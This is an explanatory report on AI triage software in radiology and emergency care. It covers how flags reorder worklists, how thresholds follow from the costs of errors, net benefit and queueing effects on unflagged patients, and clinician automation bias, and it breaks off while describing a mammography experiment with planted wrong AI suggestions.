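# How an AI triage system should behave when its output decides where clinicians look

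## What an AI triage system does

Triage is sorting patients by how urgently they need care. It exists because patients arrive faster than clinicians can see them. US emergency departments had more than 143 million visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). An AI triage system is software that does part of this sorting by examining a patient's image, record or account of symptoms before a clinician does. Its output affects whether the clinician looks at that case first, closely, late or not at all. Most of these products are in radiology. Knowable Magazine reported that about three-quarters of the roughly 1,400 AI medical devices the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early 2026 were for that specialty.

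### One scan, from scanner to reader

Suppose a man reaches hospital with a weak right arm and slurred speech. The doctors suspect a stroke and order a brain CT scan without contrast dye. The scan enters the hospital's image archive and joins the worklist, the queue of studies waiting for a radiologist. The hospital runs Annalise Enterprise, a program the FDA cleared in March 2026 (FDA, 2026).

The program fetches the scan from the archive and passes it to a neural network, which its makers trained on more than 200,000 brain CT studies labelled by radiologists. The network checks for a single finding, acute infarct, which is brain tissue that has recently died from lack of blood. A classifier of this kind produces a score that rises the more the scan resembles the labelled infarcts, and the program compares this score with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the program flags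 the scan by notifying the hospital's system, and the scan moves up the worklist. Otherwise, the program sends nothing and the scan keeps its place. The whole process takes about 80 seconds.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a program called Insight MMG scored each of the four standard mammogram views from 0 to 100, and the highest score became the score for the whole examination. The researchers flagged examinations using a threshold of 40, which an earlier study had chosen to match the specificity of the average screening radiologist. A clinician who sees only the flag cannot tell a mammogram that scored 41 from one that scored 95, or a 39 from a 2. People choose the threshold, and some products offer several. The maker of Annalise Enterprise lists five operating points (in effect, thresholds) for thin-slice scans and five for thicker-slice scans,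 each with a different trade-off between missed infarcts and false alarms.

The radiologist then sees little, by design. BriefCase-Triage, another program of this type, shows a pop-up with a compressed, unmarked grey preview of the scan. Its caption, in the clearance text that Innolitics reproduces, reads "not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only". Scaida BrainCT-ICH, which the FDA (2025) cleared in November 2025, checks for bleeding inside the skull and has no screen of its own. It sends the worklist only whether it found a suspected bleed, and the hospital decides how to display that result. An unflagged scan produces no pop-up or preview, and the radiologist reads it in the normal course of work, under the ordinary standard of care.

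### Four things the output can do

The stroke program uses its score to reorder a queue. Other systems use scores differently, and the consequences of a wrong score depend heavily on how the system uses it.

**Reordering a queue.** Worklist prioritisation changes when clinicians read each case, but they still read every case. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, describe a queue with three classes: cases a physician has asked to have read immediately, then cases the software flags, then unflagged cases. Annalise Enterprise never lowers a scan's priority, and its clearance file presents this as a safeguard. The safeguard is limited, because each flagged scan that moves up passes the unflagged scans ahead of it. If the man's infarct scores below the threshold, he may wait longer than he would without the software.

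**Marking a region or a patient.** Some programs draw an outline or a heat map on the image. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* distinguishes computer-aided detection, which only highlights an area of concern, from computer-aided diagnosis, which offers a diagnosis for the physician to review. In an emergency department, software might use the nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs to propose an urgency level, which then appears beside the patient's name. The Emergency Nurses Association cites a 2021 paper by Ivanov and colleagues on using machine learning and language processing for this purpose.

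An AI triage system can determine how many people read an examination. Some European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, which doubles the labour even though the vast majority of examinations turn out negative (Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*). MASAI, a Swedish screening trial, used software to limit which examinations got a second reader. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 while two read those scoring 10 (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) also describes designs in which the software serves as the second reader. Software can add a reader too. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*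 (2026) describes an arrangement in which an arbitrator re-examines any mammogram that two radiologists passed but the software flagged.

**Removing a case from human view.** In rule-out triage, no clinician reads the low-scoring cases. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* examines a hypothetical version for Norway's screening programme, in which the software would classify every mammogram scoring 1 to 5 as negative and no radiologist would open it. Screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, is a natural candidate in primary care. A nurse could photograph the patient's eyes at the local practice, software could grade the photographs, and only flagged patients would see an eye specialist. The US rule for triage-and-notification software, as published by FindLaw, excludes software that removes cases from the queue or marks the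 image.

One system can combine several of these functions. The MASAI software chose the number of readers and also marked suspicious regions, which the radiologists saw only after first looking at the mammogram without the marks. If the software scores a mammogram with cancer too low, the consequence depends on the function. A radiologist may read the mammogram later than otherwise, or without a mark on the cancer, or one radiologist may read it instead of two. Under rule-out triage, no radiologist reads it, and the woman is told that her result is normal.

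### The Emergency Severity Index

An AI triage system proposes urgency levels for patients, and it has to fit into the formal sorting procedure that emergency departments used long before they had software for it. In the United States, 94% of emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which the emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised in 1998. A triage nurse assigns each arriving patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent) by working through four questions in order.

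The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing. If so, the patient is level 1 and the questions stop. Otherwise, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk, whether the patient is newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, and whether the patient is in severe pain or distress. A yes to any of these can put the patient at level 2, though the handbook leaves room for judgement. For example, a patient with a painful limb injury but intact circulation and nerves can rate the pain ten out of ten and still wait, with ice and analgesics.

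For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the department will use before discharging, admitting or transferring the patient. All laboratory tests together count as one resource, so a blood count and a urine test make one, while a blood count and a chest X-ray make two. Tablets, prescriptions and the physical examination do not count.

| Level | What places a patient there | Example from the handbook |
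|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a lifesaving intervention now | Chest pain, poor circulation, systolic blood pressure of 80 |
| 2 | High risk of deterioration, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Fever in a patient on chemotherapy |
| 3 | Stable, two or more resources | Abdominal pain since morning in a 22-year-old, normal vital signs |
| 4 | Stable, one resource | Sore throat in a healthy 19-year-old who needs a culture |
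| 5 | Stable, no resources | Lost inhaler, no symptoms, needs a prescription |

The last question is about vital signs and applies to patients the nurse has so far judged stable. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider the level. The handbook describes an alert elderly patient who complains only of dizziness but has a heart rate of 32. That patient is level 1, however well he or she looks. This step gives a second check to patients who would otherwise be left to wait, which some AI triage systems don't do for the cases they leave unflagged.

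Levels 1 and 2 of the index measure danger, while levels 3 to 5 mostly measure expected work, so a program trained to reproduce the levels learns a mixture of the two. The index also rates urgency separately from the department's capacity. It sets no maximum waiting times, unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, and the Emergency Nurses Association calls it dangerous for colleagues to press a nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is full. A level 2 patient should keep that label even though a crowded department may have to make them wait.

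### Counting right and wrong flags

The basic measures of accuracy all come from one table of counts. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 scans show the disease, and the system flags 90% of the diseased scans and 10% of the healthy ones.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 (false positives) | 140 |
| Unflagged | 5 (false negatives) | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

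A false negative is a diseased case that the system leaves unflagged, and a false positive is a healthy case that it flags. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system flags, here 45 of 50. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the disease, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Writing *π* for prevalence, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, as Thompson and colleagues do, the share of cases that the system flags is

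*π* × *Se* + (1 − *π*) × (1 − *Sp*),

which in the table comes to 0.045 + 0.095, or 14%.

Both percentages in the example are 90, yet two flags in three are wrong because healthy scans outnumber diseased ones nineteen to one, and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If the disease is rarer, with a prevalence of 1%, the same system flags 9 diseased scans and 99 healthy ones, so only one flag in twelve is right. A test set can hide this effect. The makers of Scaida BrainCT-ICH tested it on 294 scans, 63.9% of which showed bleeds. With that mix, most flags from any reasonable classifier will be correct. A hospital that scans mostly healthy heads should expect a much lower proportion of correct flags.

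The definition of "diseased" matters as much as the counts. Annalise Enterprise covers infarcts with a core of at least 5 millilitres, but excludes some types, including those in the brainstem. Its sensitivity covers only the strokes it was built to find, so the calculation leaves out patients with brainstem strokes.

In emergency care the corresponding errors are under-triage, giving a patient a lower urgency than the condition warrants, and over-triage, giving a higher one. With five levels, these errors vary in size and consequence. Putting the patient with a sore throat at level 3 has little effect on the department, but putting the feverish chemotherapy patient there may leave someone with hardly any immune defence in a waiting room for hours. Being discharged later doesn't prove that a patient was over-triaged. According to the handbook, people with dangerously low blood sugar or a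 severe allergic reaction may go home the same day after treatment, but they were still level 1 when they arrived.

### Following a wrong output and ignoring a right one

These counts describe the software alone. Patients get the combined result of software and clinician, and the clinician can go wrong in either direction.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, including when the machine flags nothing. In an example from Conti and colleagues, software finds nothing on a mammogram during a busy screening session, and the radiologist quickly signs it off as negative, missing a small spiculated mass (one with spiky edges, a warning sign of cancer). Some writers use a separate term, automation complacency, for trusting a machine that has missed something. This report calls that automation bias too.

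Anchoring happens when a value or opinion seen earlier pulls a later judgement towards it. In another example from Conti and colleagues, the radiologist notices faint spiculations and worries about them, but the software has given the lesion a low malignancy score. The radiologist dismisses the worry and reports the lesion as probably benign, and a biopsy later finds invasive cancer. The first radiologist needed to look properly, but this one did look and needed to form a judgement before seeing the score. Anchoring can also happen without a machine, as when an old report of a harmless cyst sways someone reading the next year's scan.

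In both examples, the output seems to require no action from the clinician. But a radiologist who knows that the software has processed a scan learns something from the missing flag. In the table, a scan has a 1 in 20 chance of showing disease before the software runs and about a 1 in 172 chance once it has gone unflagged, so the radiologist can reasonably relax somewhat. The danger is treating 1 in 172 as zero, or assuming that the missing flag covers conditions the software never looked for, such as the brainstem stroke. The clearance file for Annalise Enterprise warns that the absence of a notification does not exclude an infarct, but radiologists work from a list of flagged and unflagged scans, not from that file. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of the company Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that the trouble comes from "letting the AI change the radiologist's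 level of suspicion without realizing it".

The opposite failure is to ignore a correct flag. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* calls the attitude behind this algorithmic aversion, and traces it partly to false alarms and the work of checking them. Kottler adds that software makes mistakes no human would make, and that one silly false positive can persuade a radiologist that the whole system is stupid. But radiologists can also come to ignore correct flags without any prejudice against machines. A radiologist working through the 140 flagged scans in the table will rightly dismiss 95 of them, and at a prevalence of 1%, eleven for every correct flag. Being right so often makes dismissal a habit, which persists when a flag is correct.

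*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* places aversion and automation bias at opposite ends of one scale of reliance, with the best performance somewhere between them. It notes that the same person may move from one end to the other as a tool becomes familiar. The scale is useful but probably too simple for triage. A radiologist tired of false alarms can dismiss the flagged scans and, in the same hour, hurry through the unflagged ones because the software found nothing there. If that radiologist trusted the system more, they might catch more of the 45 diseased scans it flagged but miss more of the 5 it did not.

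## What calculation shows about thresholds and queues

Lowering the threshold turns some false negatives into correct flags and some healthy cases into false positives. Raising it does the reverse. A hospital with a given classifier therefore has to choose which error to make more often, based on how much worse one is than the other. Once it has made that judgement, it can calculate the threshold. It can also calculate what happens to the patients the system misses, which average figures tend to obscure.

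### The threshold from the cost of each error

Suppose that a system's score is the probability *p* that a case is diseased. Let C_FN be the extra harm of leaving a diseased case unflagged, compared with flagging it, and let C_FP be the extra harm of flagging a healthy case. A flag does harm only if the case is healthy, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Leaving the case unflagged does harm only if the case is diseased, so its expected harm is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

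(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

and solving for *p* gives the threshold

*t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Decision curve analysis revisited* has the same derivation for treatment decisions, with the loss from treating a healthy person in place of C_FP and the profit from treating a sick one in place of C_FN.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/10, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1/100. A threshold of 50% is right only for someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad, though it may look neutral. Prevalence does not appear in the formula because *p* already includes it. When a hospital starts using the system on a healthier population, the scores should fall and the threshold should stay the same.

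The formula works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the cases scored at 10% are diseased. Many triage scores aren't probabilities. In the mammography program with a threshold of 40 out of 100, a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of cancer. To use the formula, a hospital would first have to find out what proportion of cases at each score turned out to be diseased. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a good prostate cancer model whose predictions are all divided by ten. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so its area under the curve (the chance that it scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one) does not change. But a man whose risk is 40% is now told it is 4%, and he declines a biopsy he needed.

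C_FN also depends on what treatment can achieve. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of people. If the side effect is as bad as the heart attack, the drug is worth taking at a risk of 10% or more, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. A drug twice as effective is worth taking at 5% or more. Similarly, in triage, a finding for which an hour's delay does lasting damage should have a lower threshold than one that can wait until tomorrow. The threshold also depends on how the score is used, so one classifier may need different thresholds for worklist prioritisation and for rule-out triage.

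### Net benefit and decision curves

People rarely agree on a single ratio of harms. Vickers and Elkin, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), proposed a way to compare tests across a range of ratios. For each threshold *t* they calculate the net benefit,

*Se* × *π* − (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *π*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

The first term is the share of all patients whom the test correctly flags. The second is the share it wrongly flags, multiplied by *t* / (1 − *t*). This fraction equals C_FP / C_FN and converts false alarms into the same unit as cases found.

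Vickers and colleagues work through a hypothetical group of men with a raised blood marker for prostate cancer, of whom 10% have the aggressive kind. Their yes-or-no test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, so per 100 men it finds 4 aggressive cancers and sends 9 men for a needless biopsy. For a doctor whose biopsy threshold is 10%, nine needless biopsies offset one cancer found, so the net benefit is 3 cancers per 100 men. Giving everyone a biopsy finds all 10 cancers but causes 90 needless biopsies, so its net benefit is zero. At that threshold the test is better than the routine practice of giving everyone a biopsy, even though it misses 6 of the 10 aggressive cancers.

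A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for each test and two more for the policies of intervening on everyone and on no one. In this example, a prediction model based on several markers has the highest net benefit at almost every threshold. Below 2 or 3%, a biopsy for everyone does better, because a person that worried about cancer shouldn't skip the biopsy on the basis of an imperfect model. The plot stops at 20%, on the grounds that it is unreasonable to demand a higher risk than that before accepting a biopsy. For a triage system, the equivalent of "intervene on everyone" is a radiologist reading every case, and any proposal for rule-out triage has to have a higher net benefit than that policy.

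### Ten thousand screening examinations

The trade-off is steep in breast screening because cancer is so rare among the people screened. A hypothetical programme might have 10,000 examinations, 70 of which show cancer, and a rule-out system that can run at either of two thresholds.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 97% |
| Specificity | 70% | 45% |
| Examinations flagged | about 3,042 | about 5,530 |
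| Cancers flagged | 63 | about 68 |
| Cancers left unflagged | 7 | about 2 |

The lower threshold flags about 5 more cancers and sends about 2,490 more examinations to a radiologist. About one in 500 of these extra examinations contains a cancer, compared with one in 143 across the whole programme.

Whether 500 readings is too many depends on the exchange rate between false positives and flagged cancers. The next table gives the net benefit at three possible rates. Net benefit is the number of cancers flagged per 10,000 examinations, minus the number of false positives weighted by the exchange rate.

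| One missed cancer is as bad as | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 needless readings | 48.1 | 40.6 | 20.4 |
| 1,000 needless readings | 60.0 | 62.4 | 60.1 |
| 5,000 needless readings | 62.4 | 66.8 | 68.0 |

The best policy depends on how many extra readings one would accept to find one more cancer. The higher threshold is best up to about 500 readings per cancer, the lower threshold is best from there to about 2,100, and reading everything is best above that. A few minutes of a radiologist's time is a small harm next to a missed cancer, so a rate in the thousands isn't absurd, and anyone who accepts a rate above about 2,100 should reject rule-out triage with this classifier. But a false positive can do more harm than taking up one reading, because some of the women will be called back for further tests. Including that harm shifts the best policy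 back towards a higher threshold.

Vendors and researchers often describe rule-out systems by their negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases that are healthy. At the higher threshold it is 6,951 out of 6,958, or 99.9%. But a program that flags nobody, and so misses all 70 cancers, has a negative predictive value of 99.3%, as does one that flags 30% of the examinations at random. When disease is this rare, nearly all unflagged cases are healthy whatever the software does, so a useful system and a useless one differ by less than one percentage point on this measure. Sensitivity and the number of cancers left unflagged show the difference much better.

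A better classifier can miss fewer cancers for the same reduction in reading. Yao and Chae discuss a study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 three-dimensional mammography examinations from Norway's screening programme. Sending only the high-scoring examinations to a radiologist could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the screen-detected cancers. The invented system at its higher threshold cuts reading by about the same amount but misses 10%. The comparison somewhat favours the Norwegian system, because the 2.7% is a share of the cancers that screening had already found and excludes interval cancers, which the screening readers did not detect.

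### When staff time is the limit

The calculations so far assume that the hospital can have as many readings as it is willing to pay for, but in practice staff are limited. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) uses the term "realized net benefit" for what a model achieves under such a limit. Its example is a model for admission to intensive care in a hospital with only three free beds. A fourth high-risk patient gains nothing from being flagged, and the best way to allocate the beds changes. If the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, it recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then wastes more because it takes up a converted bed.

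The screening example shows that setting a threshold without considering capacity can reduce the number of cancers radiologists reach. Suppose they have time for 3,042 readings. At the higher threshold, they read every flagged examination and reach 63 cancers. If someone lowers the threshold for safety and the radiologists read flagged examinations in order of arrival, they get through only 55% of them and reach about 37 cancers, 26 fewer. This happens because a plain flag doesn't distinguish an examination just over the threshold from one with an obvious tumour. If the worklist sorted the flagged examinations by score, the radiologists would reach the same 63 cancers.

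Some researchers therefore start from the workload. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, which covers palliative and end-of-life care, chose the threshold by the desired number of alerts and valued the outcomes separately. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* gives figures for such an alert budget in intensive care. To identify 90% of the patients who died within 30 days, the model had to flag 37 of every 100 patients. With a budget of 10 in 100, it identified 52% of the deaths, and a little over half of the patients it flagged died within 30 days. In a second database, eICU-CRD, the model identified only 34% of the deaths with the same budget, and it would have had to flag three-quarters of the patients to reach 90%. An alert budget fixes the workload but not the sensitivity, so a hospital that adopts one still has to measure how many of the patients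 who should be flagged are missed.

C_FP rises when radiologists' time is scarce, because it must then include the loss of whatever a radiologist would have found in the six minutes spent on a needless reading.

### Who waits in a reordered queue

The errors of worklist prioritisation are delays, and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives their size.

A radiologist working alone who needs six minutes on average for each study can read ten an hour. If nine studies an hour arrive at random moments, the radiologist is busy 90% of the time. Studies read in order of arrival then wait an average of 54 minutes, because arrivals bunch together and some studies take far longer than six minutes.

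Now add software that flags some of the studies. The radiologist reads flagged studies first, but finishes the study in hand before turning to a new one. Queueing theorists call this non-preemptive priority. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give the general formula, and for a single program it reduces to

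flagged wait = *R* / (1 − *ρ*_F)

unflagged wait = *R* / [(1 − *ρ*_F) × (1 − *ρ*)].

Here *ρ* is the share of time the radiologist is busy (0.9), and *ρ*_F is the share of time spent on flagged studies. *R* is the average time a new arrival waits for the radiologist to finish the current study. The radiologist is reading a study 90% of the time, and under the usual assumption about how reading times vary, that study has an average of six minutes left, so *R* is 5.4 minutes. If the software flags 20% of the studies, *ρ*_F is 0.18 and the flagged wait is 5.4 / 0.82 minutes.

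| Share flagged | Flagged wait | Unflagged wait | Average over all studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 20% | 6.6 minutes | 66 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 50% | 9.8 minutes | 98 minutes | 54 minutes |

The last column never changes, because reordering the queue doesn't add reading capacity. Every minute saved for a flagged patient is added to someone else's wait. An extra 12 or 44 minutes may not matter much for unflagged patients who are healthy. But a sick patient whom the AI fails to flag also waits longer, and that delay grows as the share of flagged studies rises.

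The average for diseased patients hides this. It combines the two waits in proportion to the sensitivity:

*Se* × flagged wait + (1 − *Se*) × unflagged wait.

Suppose the software finds 90% of the diseased studies when it flags 20% of all studies, and 97% when it flags 50%. Diseased patients then wait 12.5 minutes on average at both thresholds, down from 54, but the first threshold leaves 10 in 100 of them waiting 66 minutes, and the second leaves 3 in 100 waiting 98. If harm grows steadily with each minute, the two thresholds are equally good. If treatment stops working after a certain point, the choice depends on where that point falls relative to 66 and 98 minutes.

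The benefit is also much smaller in a quieter department. With five arrivals an hour instead of nine, the average wait without triage is 6 minutes, and flagging 20% of the studies saves a flagged patient less than 3 minutes.

### Models of real departments

Most of the published queueing work on triage devices comes from a group at the FDA. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) let flagged studies interrupt the radiologist, because many devices are designed that way. In the nine-an-hour example, interruption would cut the flagged wait from 6.6 minutes to 1.3 and raise the unflagged wait only slightly, to 67 minutes. Their own example has one radiologist, ten-minute readings, a prevalence of 10%, and software with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity just under 90%. The average patient with the disease waits a few minutes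 less when the radiologist is busy 30% of the time, and about 36 minutes less at 80%. A second radiologist reduces this saving, while urgent requests from physicians have little effect on it, even when they are half of all cases.

The same paper calculates how the time saved changes with the threshold. If the software flags nothing or everything, cases are read in order of arrival and nobody gains. The saving peaks in between, at the point where further false positives start to hold up the true ones. Worklist prioritisation therefore has a limit on useful flagging that rule-out triage lacks, because too many flags defeat its purpose even if radiologists' time is free.

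They also convert minutes saved into health outcomes. A meta-analysis of stroke treatment found that for every 15 minutes sooner patients were treated, 3.9% of them ended up with less disability. The conversion is optimistic because it assumes that every minute saved in the reading queue is a minute saved before treatment, but a patient whose scan is read early may still wait for a surgeon.

The FDA group then checked the model against data from a real department. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) covers 11,252 chest CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung's arteries, at the University of Chicago. About three-fifths of the scans were taken after the hospital installed a triage program. For patients who had a clot, the average time from scan to first report changed as follows:

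| | Before | After | Observed saving | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 8 am to 5 pm | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends, holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min | 2.1 min |

The daytime saving is statistically significant (95% confidence interval about 6 to 39 minutes), but the off-hours saving isn't. This fits the theory. In working hours, an examination of some kind arrived every 2.17 minutes. Three radiologists at the measured reading speeds could clear one every 2.05 minutes, so they were busy about 94% of the time. Off-hours, the same three would have been busy about 64% of the time.

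The agreement is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the researchers couldn't extract the number of radiologists from the records. Colleagues told them that three or four were usually on site. The predictions in the table assume three, and with four the predicted daytime saving drops to almost nothing. The researchers also discarded 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because staff had entered the completion time by hand, which made the report appear to come before the scan. The study does establish that the benefit depends heavily on staffing. One more radiologist on the rota would provide much of the same benefit as the software, and hospitals that report opposite results for the same product may have different staffing. The LungIMPACT trial, discussed with the other trials below, measured reporting times for chest X-rays directly.

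A single-disease model leaves out patients with other urgent conditions. Mastrianni and colleagues, also at the FDA, extended the work to several diseases and several programs, with brain scans as the example. In their simplest case, one program checks for a blocked large artery and none checks for subdural haemorrhage, a bleed beneath the brain's outer covering. Patients with a blocked artery wait less and patients with the bleed wait longer, though the added wait is smaller than the time saved. On average, the bleed patients wait under 15 minutes longer with a well-chosen threshold and about 50 minutes longer with a very low one.

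Mastrianni and colleagues then add a program for subdural bleeds and a third condition, subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the surface of the brain), which they rank as more urgent than a subdural bleed but give no program. Patients with a blocked artery or a subdural bleed benefit, while those with a subarachnoid bleed wait significantly longer than they would with no software at all. Their wait shortens only if the subdural program produces more false positives, because some of those are their scans. Ranking the programs by urgency does not help them, because unflagged scans are still read last. A department that buys triage software one disease at a time can therefore end up prioritising patients according to which products were on the market. Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data on several programs running together, so the size of the delay is a calculated estimate, but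 the order of the queue explains why these patients wait longer.

### A limit on the longest wait

An average can improve while the worst case gets worse. In *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues tracked both in a simulation of a university hospital in Hamburg. They used 1,408 real examinations to set the rates at which X-rays arrived and were reported, and 600 to set the mix of findings. They simulated 11,000 days, or about a million X-rays, in which a neural network looked for eight findings and sorted the worklist by urgency. Pneumothorax, or air in the space around the lung, ranked first.

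They tried two thresholds for the network. One held false positives to 5% and caught 82% of the pneumothoraces. The other held false negatives to 5% but wrongly flagged 20% of the X-rays without a pneumothorax. They also tried a maximum-wait rule, which moves any X-ray that has waited beyond a set limit to the front of the list, whatever its score. The table gives the average and longest time to a report, in minutes. Congestion is a build-up of fluid in the lungs.

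| | Pneumothorax | Congestion | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 / 890 | 80.5 / 916 | 80.2 / 940 |
| Few false positives | 35.6 / 1,178 | 45.3 / 2,018 | 113.9 / 2,093 |
| Few false negatives | 36.7 / 1,293 | 50.3 / 1,877 | 101.8 / 2,094 |
| Few false positives, with maximum wait | 38.5 / 979 | 47.8 / 1,357 | 114.4 / 1,412 |
| Perfect classifier | 30.3 / 320 | 35.2 / 510 | 131.5 / 2,087 |

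In the simulation, sorting by urgency more than halved the average wait for a pneumothorax. It also lengthened the longest wait by almost five hours, because a pneumothorax that the network missed went to the end of the list and newer flagged X-rays kept arriving ahead of it. Lowering the threshold did not fix this. The network then missed far fewer pneumothoraces, but each one it did miss had more flagged X-rays ahead of it, and among a million X-rays a few misses will always fall on a very busy day. The longest wait in so large a simulation is an extreme figure, so the gap between 1,178 and 1,293 minutes deserves little weight, but lowering the threshold is still the wrong way to protect patients whose pneumothorax is missed.

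The maximum-wait rule works better. For pneumothorax, it cut the longest wait by 199 minutes and added about 3 minutes to the average. Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that it solves the problem of delayed individual cases, but this goes too far. The longest wait for a pneumothorax was still 89 minutes longer than in the ordinary queue, and for congestion it was more than seven hours longer. Some excess is unavoidable because the rule brings forward every old X-ray, diseased or not. Most of them may be harmless, and on a bad day they form a queue of their own. A shorter limit gives more protection to patients the AI missed but reduces the benefit to those it flagged. With a limit of zero, every X-ray has top priority and the list returns to order of arrival.

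A hospital therefore has to choose the limit as deliberately as the threshold, and for a similar reason. The natural choice is the longest delay the hospital would accept for a patient with the most urgent finding the software can miss, including findings the software does not look for. The rule applies regardless of what disease a patient has, so it also protects the patient with a subarachnoid bleed in the FDA example. It does not help under rule-out triage, because the missed case is not in a queue.

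### What the models assume about people

All these calculations assume that the software changes only the order in which clinicians read studies. Clinicians always read flagged studies first, however many earlier flags were false, and they spend as long on each study and find the same things in it as they would without the software. Thompson and colleagues give each simulated image the same reading time with and without the device. This isolates the effect of reordering, as they intended, but the results are sensitive to this assumption.

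Suppose that in the nine-an-hour queue the radiologist, reassured by the missing flag, spends four minutes on an unflagged study instead of six. The average unflagged wait falls from 66 minutes to 11. That is a large improvement in waiting time, the measure these models use, but the radiologist also spends a third less time on the scan of the patient the software missed. Suppose instead that flagged studies take nine minutes because the radiologist has to search for whatever triggered the flag. The radiologist is then busy 99% of the time, and the unflagged wait would eventually climb to about 15 hours if those conditions continued.

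Reading times change in practice. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), eight radiologists at a Singapore hospital reported 1,054 chest X-rays, first in order of arrival and then from a worklist sorted by AI. The median time to report an X-ray that the software had classed as normal fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. For critical X-rays, it fell from 3 minutes to just under 2. Much of the drop must come from the software's draft reports, which the radiologists had to use in the second round. They were also rereading X-rays they had reported at least four weeks earlier. The study can't separate the effects of the drafts and the rereading from the effect of less careful reading of the normal X-rays, but it shows that the time spent on a case can depend heavily on the software's output.

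If the radiologist acts on only half the flags, and chooses them no better than at random, the average wait for diseased patients in the example with 20% flagged rises from 12.5 minutes to about 35. This removes more than half of the benefit of flagging, even though the software's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Standard decision curves also assume that clinicians do not intervene when a patient has no flag, which is accurate for rule-out triage and wrong for most other designs. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, which looks at palliative care, allows for clinicians who act on their own judgement when no alert comes. This lowers the model's estimated value, because ordinary care would have caught some of the same patients. The same correction applies to harm. A radiologist who still reads an unflagged scan may find the cancer, so C_FN is the harm of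 a miss multiplied by the extra chance that the radiologist overlooks the disease because there was no flag. That extra chance can't be calculated, and the next section covers experiments designed to estimate it.

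## Experiments on clinicians reading with an AI that errs

To measure how far a wrong output misleads a clinician, researchers need cases where they know both the right answer and the AI's mistake. Few such cases turn up in a day's work, so most experimenters collect or invent them. The right comparison depends on the hospital's decision. A hospital choosing a threshold for software it already has needs to compare missing flags with correct ones, while a hospital deciding whether to install the software needs to compare a wrong output with no output.

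### Planted errors

The best-known experiment, published in 2023 by Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues, compared wrong AI outputs with correct ones. The Radiological Society of North America describes the design in a news report, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Twenty-seven radiologists gave 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, which helps doctors decide what to do next. With each mammogram, they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

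*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group put in the correct category:

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

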